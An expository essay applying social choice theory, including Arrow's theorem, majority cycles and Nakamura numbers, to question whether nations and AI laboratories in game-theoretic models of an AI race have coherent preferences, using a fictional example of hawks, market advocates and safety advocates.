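# Social choice theory and whether nations and laboratories have coherent preferences in an AI race

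## What race models assume about nations and laboratories

Social choice theory is a field of economics and political science that studies how individual preferences combine into group decisions. It goes back to the eighteenth century, when the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority voting can give contradictory results. It took its modern form after the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. An AI race is a competition among nations, or among the companies that build the most capable AI systems ("laboratories"), to be the first to reach some very powerful form of AI.

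Researchers who model AI races mathematically usually treat the United States, China or a laboratory as a unitary actor, meaning a single player with one consistent set of preferences. Social choice theory shows that a group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. If a nation's preferences are inconsistent, the claim that racing, or stopping, is in its interest may have no definite meaning.

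### The players in a race model

A strategic model of a race uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The modeller names the players, lists each player's options, and assigns each player a number, called a payoff, for every combination of choices. A player counts as rational if it picks the option with the highest payoff given what it expects the others to do. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Modellers look for these equilibria because they are the outcomes that can last.

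Companies and countries play the same role in these models. The introduction to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lists firms, laboratories and states as possible racers. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose in each round between Safe, which moves a company forward by 1 unit, and Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, unless a random setback wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback depends on how often the company played Unsafe. The literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to approach a rising safety threshold while sharing one risk of disaster.

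Race models can simplify the preferences of countries even further. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each of two competing economies maximises a "security utility function", $U_i = m_i - \psi m_j$, where $m_i$ is its own AI capability, $m_j$ is its rival's, and $\psi > 0$ is the weight it gives to the rival's capability. A single value of $\psi$ has to represent everything that the people of a country think about the rival.

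*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to work out when two rival states would each do best to stop work on artificial superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every economically relevant field. Each state either races or pauses. For each state, the contest can end in a safe win (it builds the system first and keeps control), a safe loss (its rival builds the system first and keeps control) or a catastrophe, in which someone loses control of the system and both states suffer.

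Four quantities determine which policy is best for a state. The capability gap is the leading state's combined advantage in computing power, research and economic output. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of losing control, C, is measured relative to the value of a safe win, and Roussel and colleagues let it exceed 1, so a disaster can outweigh any benefit of winning. Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether anyone can build such a system at all.

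An expected-utility formula turns these into one number for each state and each policy. When C is high enough relative to the rest, both states do best to pause. When it is low, both race, even if both know that the race may ruin them. Between these extremes, there is one region where each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and another where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints.

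The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be built safely. Roussel and colleagues model the players in the usual way for the field but are unusually candid about it, listing among the limitations, "We treat nations themselves as rational actors." They add that real policy comes from many agents inside each nation. Their example is the United States, where a ruling party that faces an election every four years may make short-term decisions that contradict the nation's rational long-term ones.

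That caveat still assumes that the nation has long-term preferences of its own and that domestic politics pulls policy away from them. Social choice theory raises the more awkward possibility that the nation has no such preferences.

### What a preference ranking is

A modeller can write down payoffs for a player only if the player has a complete and transitive preference ranking of the options. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the player prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a player who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

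A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University present a theorem that, over a finite set of options, such a function can represent a player's preferences if and only if they are total (that is, complete), reflexive and transitive. Reflexivity only requires each option to be at least as good as itself, so completeness and transitivity are the substantive requirements.

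One half of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose a player prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function u representing these preferences would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) cannot be larger than itself.

The player also has no best option, because it prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. It therefore cannot choose the best available option or the best response to its rival, and the idea of a Nash equilibrium depends on best responses. An exercise in the same notes describes Fred, who will pay a dollar to trade any option for one he strictly prefers. With circular preferences, he pays a dollar to go from A to C, another to go from C to B, and a third to go from B to A. He ends up with the option he started with and three dollars less, and he would make the same trades again.

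Race models need more than a ranking of outcomes, because they multiply payoffs by probabilities. Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Modeling Strategic Situations*, ask why a single number should represent an agent's preferences and why the agent should maximise the expected value of that number. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the conditions under which preferences can be represented this way, and they cover preferences over lotteries as well as over certain outcomes. A player that cannot consistently rank three certain outcomes already fails these conditions.

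### Whose interest a state pursues

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against a race from the racers' own premises. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states follow defensive realism, a theory of international relations in which states put their own survival and security first. On that view, a state has a utility function that ranks being at the mercy of an adversary lowest. Each state then does best under mutual restraint, which they score at 10, followed by racing alone at 2, racing together at 1, and holding back alone at 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to.

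Much of the argument here depends on treating each state as a single player. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could establish trust in an agreement just by showing that they are reliably rational. They also attribute beliefs to "the US". In one illustration, the US believes there is a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not, which would be just as bad. A state whose priority is survival would therefore build superintelligence.

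If the figure were 5% instead of 20%, the same state with the same goal would hold back. The officials who would have to supply it may not agree.

In Katzke and Futerman's section on the concentration of power, the interests of the state and its citizens diverge. Whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would hold a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Katzke and Futerman count the likely end of liberal democracy as a loss to the United States, though it would hardly be a loss to the people who ended it.

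In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, though Dung also co-wrote the paper by Roussel and colleagues, so the two works are not fully independent. They dispute the view that a nation serves its own interest by racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They set aside whose victory would be morally better for the world and consider only the nation's security and prosperity, though they allow that the actor could be a company.

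Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute how an actor in an AI race ranks four outcomes: nobody races, both race, it races alone, or the other races alone. On the racing view, the order from best to worst is racing alone, nobody racing, both racing, and being left behind, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead put nobody racing first and racing alone second. They ask readers to put little weight on the numbers in their tables beyond the order, but even an order requires transitivity. Someone who accepts that mutual restraint beats racing alone, and that racing alone beats a mutual race, will conclude without noticing the step that mutual restraint beats a mutual race. That step is safe for one person, but a majority can accept both premises and reject the conclusion.

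### Three meanings of national interest

Scholars of international relations have long asked what "the nation's interest" means in such arguments. The political scientist Slantchev (2005) distinguishes three answers in an introductory lecture, *Domestic Politics and Social Choice*.

One account is that the national interest is objective and exists whether or not the state recognises it. Realists say it is survival, while liberals tend to say it is economic well-being. A second account is that it is whatever elites choose. People with better access to the state use it to pursue their own goals and then promote the resulting policies to the public, in democracies and dictatorships alike. A third account, which democrats favour, is that it is the aggregate of citizens' preferences, combined by voting or a similar procedure.

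The three papers on superintelligence and AGI all assume that states have an objective interest. For Roussel and colleagues it is survival, prosperity and position in the international system; for Katzke and Futerman, survival; and for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, security and prosperity. Slantchev writes that "States do not have preferences, people do." He regards objective interest as a simplifying assumption, and a narrow one, because it identifies the most important goal but gives little guidance on less extreme matters.

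Social choice theorems are about combining the rankings of individual members, so they don't apply to an interest that exists independently of what anyone prefers. They do apply to the citizens' version, and also to the elite version, because a ruling elite has several members who must turn their separate rankings into one decision. They don't apply to a single ruler who decides everything, since there is only one ranking. Appealing to an objective interest avoids the problem less than it seems to. Even if a government's goal is survival, people must still judge which AI policy makes catastrophe least likely, and when several of them have a say, their judgments must be combined.

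The step from people's views to a state's is easy to miss. To argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls and a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures. They concede that public worry need not change policy, so they also cite an American executive order and a declaration on AI risk that twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley Park in England. Turning this evidence into one value of C for each state requires aggregation, and they give no rule for it.

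Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This poll settles only the comparison between building now and waiting. Ranking three policies requires three such comparisons, and their results must not form a cycle.

### Three factions and a majority cycle

Suppose a nation must choose between running a single state project to build superintelligence, letting private companies race to build it, and imposing a moratorium. These policies loosely resemble positions that Katzke and Futerman describe in the debate of late 2024. A commission advising Congress called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the dominant view in Washington favoured a general technological lead over China, and some writers proposed a global moratorium. The three factions below and their rankings are fictional.

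| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | State-run project | Private race | Moratorium |
| Market advocates | Private race | Moratorium | State-run project |
| Safety advocates | Moratorium | State-run project | Private race |

Hawks want the state in command, but would rather rely on companies than halt and give a rival time to catch up. Market advocates want companies to compete, and they prefer a halt to a state takeover because the companies would survive a halt, while a takeover would end the industry. Safety advocates want a halt, and failing that they would rather oversee one state project than several companies rushing to compete.

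Suppose each faction has one vote and the nation decides by majority rule, so that it prefers one option to another whenever more factions do. The project beats the private race 2 to 1, with the votes of hawks and safety advocates. The private race beats the moratorium 2 to 1, with the votes of hawks and market advocates. The moratorium beats the project 2 to 1, with the votes of market advocates and safety advocates.

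So the project beats the race, the race beats the moratorium, and the moratorium beats the project. This is a majority cycle, and none of the policies is a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. The majority preference is complete, because every pair of policies has a majority winner, but it is not transitive, even though each faction's own ranking is. No utility function can therefore represent this nation's preferences.

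Slantchev constructs an example of the same pattern in a group much smaller than a nation. In his version of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, three of President Kennedy's advisers weigh a naval blockade, military action and diplomacy. Robert Kennedy ranks them in that order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff prefers military action, then diplomacy, then the blockade, and Adlai Stevenson prefers diplomacy, then the blockade, then military action. A majority prefers the blockade to military action, military action to diplomacy, and diplomacy to the blockade. The example shows that three people are enough to produce a cycle, and three directors on a laboratory's board with similarly divided rankings would produce one too. It is not evidence that Kennedy's committee really cycled, because Slantchev simplified the advisers' views for teaching.

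Majority preferences can form a cycle only when there are at least three options. Roussel and colleagues allow each state only two policies, to race or to pause, on the ground that governments really do choose in this coarse way. With two policies, an odd number of voters always produces a majority for one, so the state has a majority-preferred reply to any given move by its rival. The model therefore rules out one source of incoherence by assumption. Roussel and colleagues suggest, as an extension, a third policy under which a state continues development but pays more attention to safety. With three policies, majority preferences over the state's replies can form a cycle.

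### Disagreement, incoherence and unpredictability

A nation can have a coherent ranking of outcomes even if its members disagree, and its actions can be predictable even if it has no coherent ranking. People who doubt that nations are unitary actors often infer from disagreement that a nation has no coherent ranking, and then that nobody can predict what it will do.

Suppose the market advocates fear a halt more than a state takeover, so they swap their second and third choices and now rank the private race first, the project second and the moratorium last. The three factions still have different favourites, but the cycle disappears. Hawks and safety advocates prefer the project to the private race, hawks and market advocates prefer the project to the moratorium, and the private race still beats the moratorium. The nation now has a coherent majority ranking with the project on top, and a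 modeler could reasonably assign it payoffs.

Whether a group's preferences are coherent depends on both its members' rankings and the rule for combining them. The factions in the table produce a cycle under majority rule, but if a president decided alone, the nation's policy would follow the president's own transitive ranking. A cycle does not mean that anyone is confused or badly informed. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meeting Arrow's conditions, short of dictatorship, can guarantee coherent group preferences, but as Slantchev notes, those preferences can still be coherent in some cases.

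Slantchev argues that circular preferences make an actor unpredictable, because any choice is consistent with them. If the nation in the example adopts the moratorium, defenders of that policy can point out that a majority prefers it to the project and the project to the private race. Defenders of the other two policies can make an equally good argument, so an analyst who knows only the rankings cannot rule out any of the three.

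However, analysts usually know more than how the factions rank the policies. If companies are already racing and the constitution allows a change of policy only when all three factions agree, the market advocates will block every proposal because they already have their first choice. The private race will continue for as long as they hold that view, so the nation's behaviour is predictable even though its majority preference is still circular.

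A government can also have coherent preferences and still be hard to predict. A sole ruler may have a coherent ranking but keep it secret, which leaves rival governments guessing. An election may replace one coherent government with another that ranks the options differently, so that policy reverses without any cycle. Both cases bear on Katzke and Futerman's hope that two states could build trust by showing each other that they are reliably rational. A rival government needs confidence about future conduct, which a transitive ranking held by today's leaders does not provide.

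## Arrow's theorem and what a coherent group ranking costs

Majority rule gave the nation of hawks, market advocates and safety advocates a circular preference, which raises the question of whether a better procedure could turn any set of rankings into a coherent group ranking. From the eighteenth century onwards, Condorcet, Jean-Charles de Borda and others studied particular voting procedures one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow took a new approach by listing properties that a procedure ought to have and working out which procedures have all of them. He found that no procedure does when there are three or more options.

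### What the theorem states

Arrow takes a fixed list of options and a fixed, finite group of members. Each member has a preference ranking, which may contain ties. A profile is the list of all the members' rankings, and an aggregation rule turns each profile into a group preference. The theorem is that, with three or more options, no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
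- Transitive ranking: the result is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
- Pareto condition: if every member strictly prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how the members rank A against B. If every member compares A and B the same way in two profiles, the group must do so too.
- Non-dictatorship: no member is so powerful that, in every profile and for every pair, the group strictly prefers A to B whenever that member does.

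There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed, so three factions can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. The rule must work for every one of them.

If any one condition is dropped, some rule satisfies the rest. Majority rule violates only transitivity, and letting the hawks decide everything violates only non-dictatorship. A rule that always ranks the project first, the private race second and the moratorium third, whatever anyone thinks, violates only the Pareto condition. The Borda count, which gives three points to each member's first choice, two to the second and one to the third, violates only independence. Restricting the domain also works if the factions' rankings are similar in certain ways.

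### From power over one pair to dictatorship

The usual proof uses decisive coalitions, which are sets of members whose shared preference settles the group's preference. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Goldman 1998) follows Amartya Sen's version, which starts with a weaker condition. A coalition is almost decisive for A over B if the group prefers A to B whenever everyone in the coalition does and everyone outside it prefers B to A. It is decisive for A over B if the group prefers A to B whenever everyone in the coalition does, whatever the outsiders prefer.

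Suppose a rule meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship, and suppose the hawks are almost decisive for the project over the private race. The rule must handle every profile, so we can choose one in which the hawks rank the project first, the race second and the moratorium third. The other two factions rank the race above both the project and the moratorium, and we leave open how they compare those two.

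The nation prefers the project to the race because the hawks are almost decisive on that pair, and it prefers the race to the moratorium because everyone does. By transitivity, it prefers the project to the moratorium. We have fixed only the hawks' ranking of the project and the moratorium, and by independence the nation's ranking of those two depends only on how individuals rank them. So the hawks' power over the first pair extends to this one, and the nation prefers the project to the moratorium whenever they do, even if everyone else disagrees.

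A mirror-image profile shows that the hawks are decisive for the moratorium over the race. The hawks rank the moratorium first, the project second and the race third, while the others rank both the moratorium and the race above the project. Repeating the two moves covers every pair in both directions, so a coalition that is almost decisive on one pair is decisive on all of them.

The other half of the proof shrinks the coalition. Starr and Moon (2010) use a profile with three blocs, which has the same pattern as the three factions whose majorities cycle. Each faction ranks the options in the same circular order of project, race and moratorium, starting from its own favourite.

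Suppose the hawks and market advocates together are decisive. Both prefer the race to the moratorium, so the nation does as well. Now consider how the nation compares the project with the moratorium:

- If it prefers the project, it has sided with the hawks against both other factions. The hawks are then almost decisive on that pair, and so decisive on every pair.
- If it does not prefer the project, the moratorium is at least as good as the project. Since the race beats the moratorium, the race must beat the project. Only the market advocates hold that view, so they are decisive on every pair.

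Either way, one of the two factions is decisive on its own. The same argument shows that any decisive coalition with more than one member contains a smaller decisive coalition. By the Pareto condition the whole group is decisive, so we can start there and repeat the argument. Because the group is finite, the process ends with one member who is decisive on every pair, and that member is a dictator.

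Cato notes that most published proofs use these two steps, called field expansion and group contraction. The proof requires the rule to cover profiles like the one that makes majorities cycle. If a group's members could never hold such rankings, the coalition would not have to shrink.

### Cabinets, legislatures and boards

Arrow described his conditions as value judgments about how a society should decide. Anyone applying the theorem to an actual government has to ask whether it meets those conditions in practice, because a body that violates one of them may have a coherent ranking. *Social Choice and System Structure in World Politics* (Morrow 1988) took this approach to international relations, analysing three mechanisms of collective choice to see which of Arrow's conditions each one violates. The judgments below are based on how decision-making bodies usually work, not on data about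 particular ones.

A cabinet plausibly violates Arrow's non-dictatorship condition if a strong president can overrule every minister. A prime minister who needs colleagues' support has less power, but outsiders can easily misjudge how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that votes by majority, in which one member, Zelig, adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest to him. Two of the three votes are therefore always identical, and Zelig is always on the winning side. He meets Arrow's definition of a dictator even though he only copies others. Similarly, cabinet decisions would match a prime minister's stated position whether the prime minister commands the cabinet or waits to see where most ministers stand.

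For a legislature, the condition most likely to fail is transitivity. Unrestricted domain is a fair description, because voters in different places choose the members and nobody can limit the rankings they bring. No single member is a dictator, and a unanimous chamber can normally get its way, although a court may stop it. Independence holds when members vote on one option against another, because each ballot records only a view on that pair. It holds less well when members trade votes, because a vote on one bill then reflects how much the member cares about another. A legislature whose members do not trade votes has no guarantee of a coherent ranking.

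A company's board plausibly violates unrestricted domain. Founders, large shareholders or sitting directors often choose the new directors, and they have little reason to pick someone whose rankings differ greatly from their own. This may be enough for majority rule to produce a coherent ranking. But directors chosen because they agree about growth may still disagree about a kind of decision nobody had in mind when choosing them, such as whether to release, delay or abandon a dangerous system. If one founder controls most of the votes, the company violates non-dictatorship instead, and the directors' disagreements no longer affect its ranking.

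### What weaker kinds of coherence cost

Arrow requires a group ranking to be complete and transitive, but there are several ways to relax this requirement. A group preference is quasi-transitive if strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be. It is acyclic if strict preference never forms a cycle. If a group with acyclic preferences prefers A to B and B to C, it may be indifferent between A and C, but it cannot prefer C to A. A group may also keep full transitivity and leave some pairs unranked.

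Relaxing the demand allows rules without a dictator, but under fairly mild conditions some member still has a veto. A member has a veto if, for any options A and B, the group never strictly prefers A to B when that member strictly prefers B to A. A rule is neutral if it treats all options alike. It is monotonic if extra support for an option never hurts that option. It is positively responsive if one member's shift towards an option is enough to break a tie in that option's favour. Every row of the table assumes unrestricted domain, independence and at least three options.

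| What the group preference must be | Further conditions | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | Pareto | A dictator |
| Complete and quasi-transitive | Pareto | An oligarchy, each of whose members has a veto |
| Transitive, with unranked pairs allowed | Pareto | A ruling group; a pair stays unranked if two of its members disagree about it |
| Complete and acyclic | Pareto, positive responsiveness | At least one member with a veto |
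| Complete and acyclic | Neutrality, monotonicity, at least as many options as members | At least one member with a veto |
| Complete and acyclic | Pareto, more options than members | At least one member with a veto over some pairs |

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the oligarchy result in 1969. In an oligarchy, the group strictly prefers A to B if all the oligarchs do, and never when any oligarch strictly prefers B to A. Gibbard called this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any single deputy to block business in the old Polish parliament. Sen had already found such a rule, in which every member is an oligarch, and conceded that few people would find it attractive.

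Payoffs still cannot always represent an oligarchy's preferences. Suppose two ministers share power and one ranks the project, the race, then the moratorium, while the other ranks the moratorium, the project, then the race. They agree only that the project beats the race, so the government strictly prefers the project to the race but is indifferent between the moratorium and either of them. No payoffs fit these preferences, because the two ties would make the payoffs of the project and the race equal.

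Giving up completeness leads to much the same distribution of power. Weymark's *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* shows that a group still exists whose members settle any question they agree on. When two members have opposite strict preferences over a pair of options, the government leaves that pair unranked.

Acyclicity is the minimum a group needs to always have something to choose. Blau and Deb (1977) point out in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto* that it permits a choice from every subset of a finite list of options. A nation with acyclic preferences would always have at least one reply to a rival's move that it did not want to exchange for another, even if it could not rank all its replies.

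Even this much coherence can require giving some faction a veto. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023) state Blau and Deb's theorem, the row that requires neutrality and monotonicity, exactly in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*. The three factions show why it holds, because each link in their cycle has only one opponent: the market advocates oppose ranking the project above the race, the safety advocates oppose ranking the race above the moratorium, and the hawks oppose ranking the moratorium above the project. If no faction has a veto, any two can outvote the third on some pair of options and therefore, by neutrality and monotonicity, on every pair. All three links then hold, and the nation has a cycle. Preventing the cycle requires letting at least one faction block the other two.

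Blau and Deb's theorem needs at least as many options as members, so it has little bearing on a national electorate choosing among a handful of parties. It does apply to three factions or a small committee with a long list of proposals. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein's 1972 result, which assumes positive responsiveness, does not need a long list. Ferejohn and Grether (1977), in *Some new impossibility theorems*, summarise its conditions: acyclic group preferences for every profile, the Pareto condition, independence and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness is the most questionable condition, because many institutions require more than one changed vote to break a deadlock.

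Duggan (2016), in *Limits of acyclic voting*, removes most of that protection. Under his condition, a tie has to break only when roughly a third of the voters reverse their preference in the same direction. With three or more options, some voter still has a veto. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, drop responsiveness, neutrality and monotonicity. They show that when there are more options than members, at least one person can veto some minimum number of pairwise decisions, and that this minimum approaches all of them as the number of options grows.

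### How many votes prevent a cycle

Real institutions often try to avoid erratic decisions by requiring more than a simple majority. The Japanese game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura worked out in the 1970s when this succeeds. For a rule under which q of n members must agree before the group prefers one option to another, the Nakamura number is

$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{n-q} \right\rceil,$$

which is n/(n − q) rounded up to a whole number. Cycles are impossible when there are fewer options than this number. With that many options or more, some profile produces a cycle.

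In a group of n people, a cycle among k options has k links, and each link needs a winning coalition of at least q people, which leaves out at most n − q. If the k coalitions together leave out fewer than n people, at least one person belongs to all of them. That person would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on back to A, which is impossible for someone with a transitive ranking. A cycle therefore requires k(n − q) to be at least n.

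The table applies the formula to a board of nine directors.

| Votes required out of nine | Nakamura number | Most options with no possible cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 | No limit | Any number |

Raising the requirement from five votes to six still allows a cycle among three options. With seven, any four winning coalitions leave out at most eight of the nine directors between them, so four options can't form a cycle, but five can. For example, the directors could split into four pairs and a single director, with the first pair ranking the options A, B, C, D, E, the next pair B, C, D, E, A, and so on, each group starting one letter later. Only the directors whose list starts with B prefer B to A, so at least seven prefer A to B. For the same reason, at least seven prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to A.

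An even number of members can help a small committee avoid cycles. A majority of a four-member committee is three votes, which gives a Nakamura number of 4, so its majority preferences cannot form a cycle among three options.

A supermajority rule can leave a group undecided. Suppose the board of nine has three hawks, three market advocates and three safety advocates, and needs seven votes to prefer one policy to another. Every comparison splits six to three, so the board prefers no policy to any other. Its preferences therefore contain no cycle, and it keeps the status quo. If three directors then reverse their view on one pair, the majority on that pair can switch sides without changing the result. The seven-vote rule avoids giving anyone a veto, despite the theorems of Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein and of Duggan, because it responds too little to changes of mind.

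### Does the theorem apply to real nations?

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to groups, as if a society were a person who ought to be rational. This is a serious objection to using Arrow's theorem to criticise democracy, since a legislature can do its work without a group ranking. It does not defend models of a race between nations, because those models treat each nation as a person.

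Another objection is that the theorem rules out a procedure that gives a coherent ranking for every possible profile, but a nation has only one profile at a time, and that profile may yield a coherent ranking. The economist Ian Little argued in 1952 that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new social ranking, which need not correspond in any particular way to the old one. On this view, the independence condition, which links the results for different profiles, has no justification. Paul Samuelson likewise held that a social ranking needs to be defined only for the preferences people actually have.

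In the 1970s Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem for a single profile of individual preferences. They replaced independence with a requirement that the group rank two pairs of options alike whenever the pattern of individual preferences is the same for both. Samuelson found this absurd because it excludes everything about the options except who prefers what. For instance, whether a policy would break a treaty could not affect the group's ranking unless it changed somebody's own ranking.

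Little and Samuelson are right that Arrow's theorem cannot show that the United States, China or any laboratory has incoherent preferences. That requires evidence about the actual rankings and the actual procedure. But given the theorem, we cannot skip this evidence and assume that a group's preferences are coherent because its constitution is sensible. Little's argument also does not help a body that votes on one pair of options at a time, because its procedure satisfies independence whether or not anyone can justify the condition.

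### Does independence discard too much?

Independence excludes information that many people would consider relevant. The political theorist Gerry Mackie illustrates this with the American presidential election of 2000. Independence sensibly excludes voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln from the comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore, but it also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Where voters ranked Nader might have partly indicated how strongly they preferred Bush to Gore or Gore to Bush.

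The Borda count uses this information. Suppose the running example gains a fourth policy, a state project under military command, and each faction gives four points to its first choice, three to its second, two to its third and one to its last. If every faction ranks the military project last, the other three policies tie at 9 points each. If the hawks and safety advocates then move it up to just below the civilian project, the civilian project keeps its 9 points, but the moratorium falls to 8 and the private race to 7. The nation's ranking of those three policies has changed from a tie to a strict order, even though no faction has changed how it ranks them against each other.

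Whether that is an improvement depends on why the two factions moved the military project. If they sincerely came to like it better than the race, the new positions suggest that they regard the civilian project as far better than the race, and the count reflects a real difference. But both factions prefer the civilian project to the race, so they gain from the move and could have made it for that reason alone. The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence on the ground that voting methods without it are highly vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. Borda is said to have answered this objection by saying that his method was intended for honest people, but we can't safely assume that factions fighting over superintelligence will be honest.

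Grades are another way to bring in more information. Members grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the group ranks the options by their median grade. With an odd number of members, this meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki based a voting method on this idea, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left out grading.

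This method requires each grade to mean the same thing to everyone. Suppose the hawks call the project excellent and the race acceptable, while the market advocates call the project terrible and the race excellent. The safety advocates call the race terrible, so its median grade is acceptable. If they call the project poor, its median is poor and it ranks below the race. If they call it good, its median is good and it ranks above the race, even though they prefer the project to the race in both cases. When members may set very different thresholds for each grade, the grades carry no more information than the rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

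### Utilities that people can compare

Arrow allowed only rankings into his framework because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen (1970) replaced each person's ranking with a utility function to examine this assumption separately. He found that knowing the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape the impossibility, and that there must also be some way of comparing those strengths between people.

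Adding people's utilities is meaningful only if there is a reason to think that one unit for one person matches one unit for another. Suppose one minister assigns utility 1 to a treaty and 0 to a race, and another assigns 0 to the treaty and 0.6 to the race. The treaty has the higher total, 1 to 0.6. But a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no natural unit, so we can double all the second minister's numbers without changing the preferences they describe. The race then has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.

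With such a reason, coherent group rankings are easy to find. Utilitarianism ranks options by total utility, and John Rawls's difference principle ranks them by how well the worst-off people do. Both give a transitive ranking for any profile without a dictator, but they violate Arrow's original independence condition because their rankings depend on more than who prefers which option.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up members' utilities. He showed that if each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This is close to what a race model needs, because the modeller can multiply the group's payoff by probabilities. The theorem does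 not supply the weights, so someone has to decide how much a hawk's fear of a rival counts against a safety advocate's fear of losing control.

A philosopher might choose the weights based on what is fair, but a modeller predicting what a government will do needs weights that reflect political influence, which can shift with an election or a change of chief executive.

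## When majorities cycle and when they cannot

The hawks, market advocates and safety advocates produce a cycle because the example assigns them rankings that conflict in the specific way a cycle requires. Arrow's theorem guarantees that troublesome sets of rankings exist, but it doesn't establish how often real groups hold them. If they are very rare, a modeller who treats a nation's majority as a unitary actor will seldom be wrong.

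### If every ranking were equally likely

One way to estimate the risk of a cycle is to assume that each voter is equally likely to hold any strict ranking of the options, independently of the other voters. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. Three options have six strict rankings, so three voters have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles.

In a three-voter cycle, all the voters follow the same circular order but start at different points, as the three factions do. There are two circular orders (A, B, C and A, C, B), and each has six ways to assign the three starting points to the three voters. So 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle, or 5.6%.

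The probability rises to 8.7% with 101 voters and levels off at about 8.8%. If the three two-way votes were independent coin tosses, it would be 25%, because two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles. But each voter's transitive ranking ties the votes together. Three of the six rankings put A above B, and two of those three also put A above C, so an option that wins one two-way vote will probably win the other. In a very large electorate, the chance that some option beats both of the others is

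$$3\left(\frac{1}{4}+\frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi}\right)\approx 0.912,$$

which leaves 8.8% for cycles.

The risk grows quickly with the number of options. Simulations of 25 voters under impartial culture give these chances that no option beats all the others:

| Number of options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no Condorcet winner | 8.4% | 16.6% | 24.2% | 35.7% | 47.5% |

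Another common assumption is that every possible tally, meaning the number of voters who hold each ranking, is equally likely. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the resulting probability of a cycle as 1/16, or 6.25%, for three options and many voters. The social choice theorists Gehrlein and Lepelley estimate that more than half of the probability studies in their field rely on one of these two assumptions.

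### Why equal likelihood overstates the risk

Under impartial culture, every two-way vote is expected to tie, so chance alone decides the winner, and the three majorities sometimes form a cycle. Real populations usually lean one way on most pairs. If 55% of a large population prefers A to B, A will win that vote almost every time. Majorities in a large electorate will then cycle only if the population's leanings form a cycle. Regenwetter et al. therefore use preference distributions inspired by surveys instead of theoretical ones.

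Even narrow majorities seldom turn into a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) illustrate this in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* with a survey of 938 people about the 2017 Dutch election. The centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. With margins of 15 and 8, it seems easy for both results to flip, which could create a cycle.

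But only one strict ranking, with GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, pushes both results in the required direction, and about 5% of the respondents held it. Adding 16 people to the survey would flip both results only if all 16 held this ranking, and the chance of that is practically zero.

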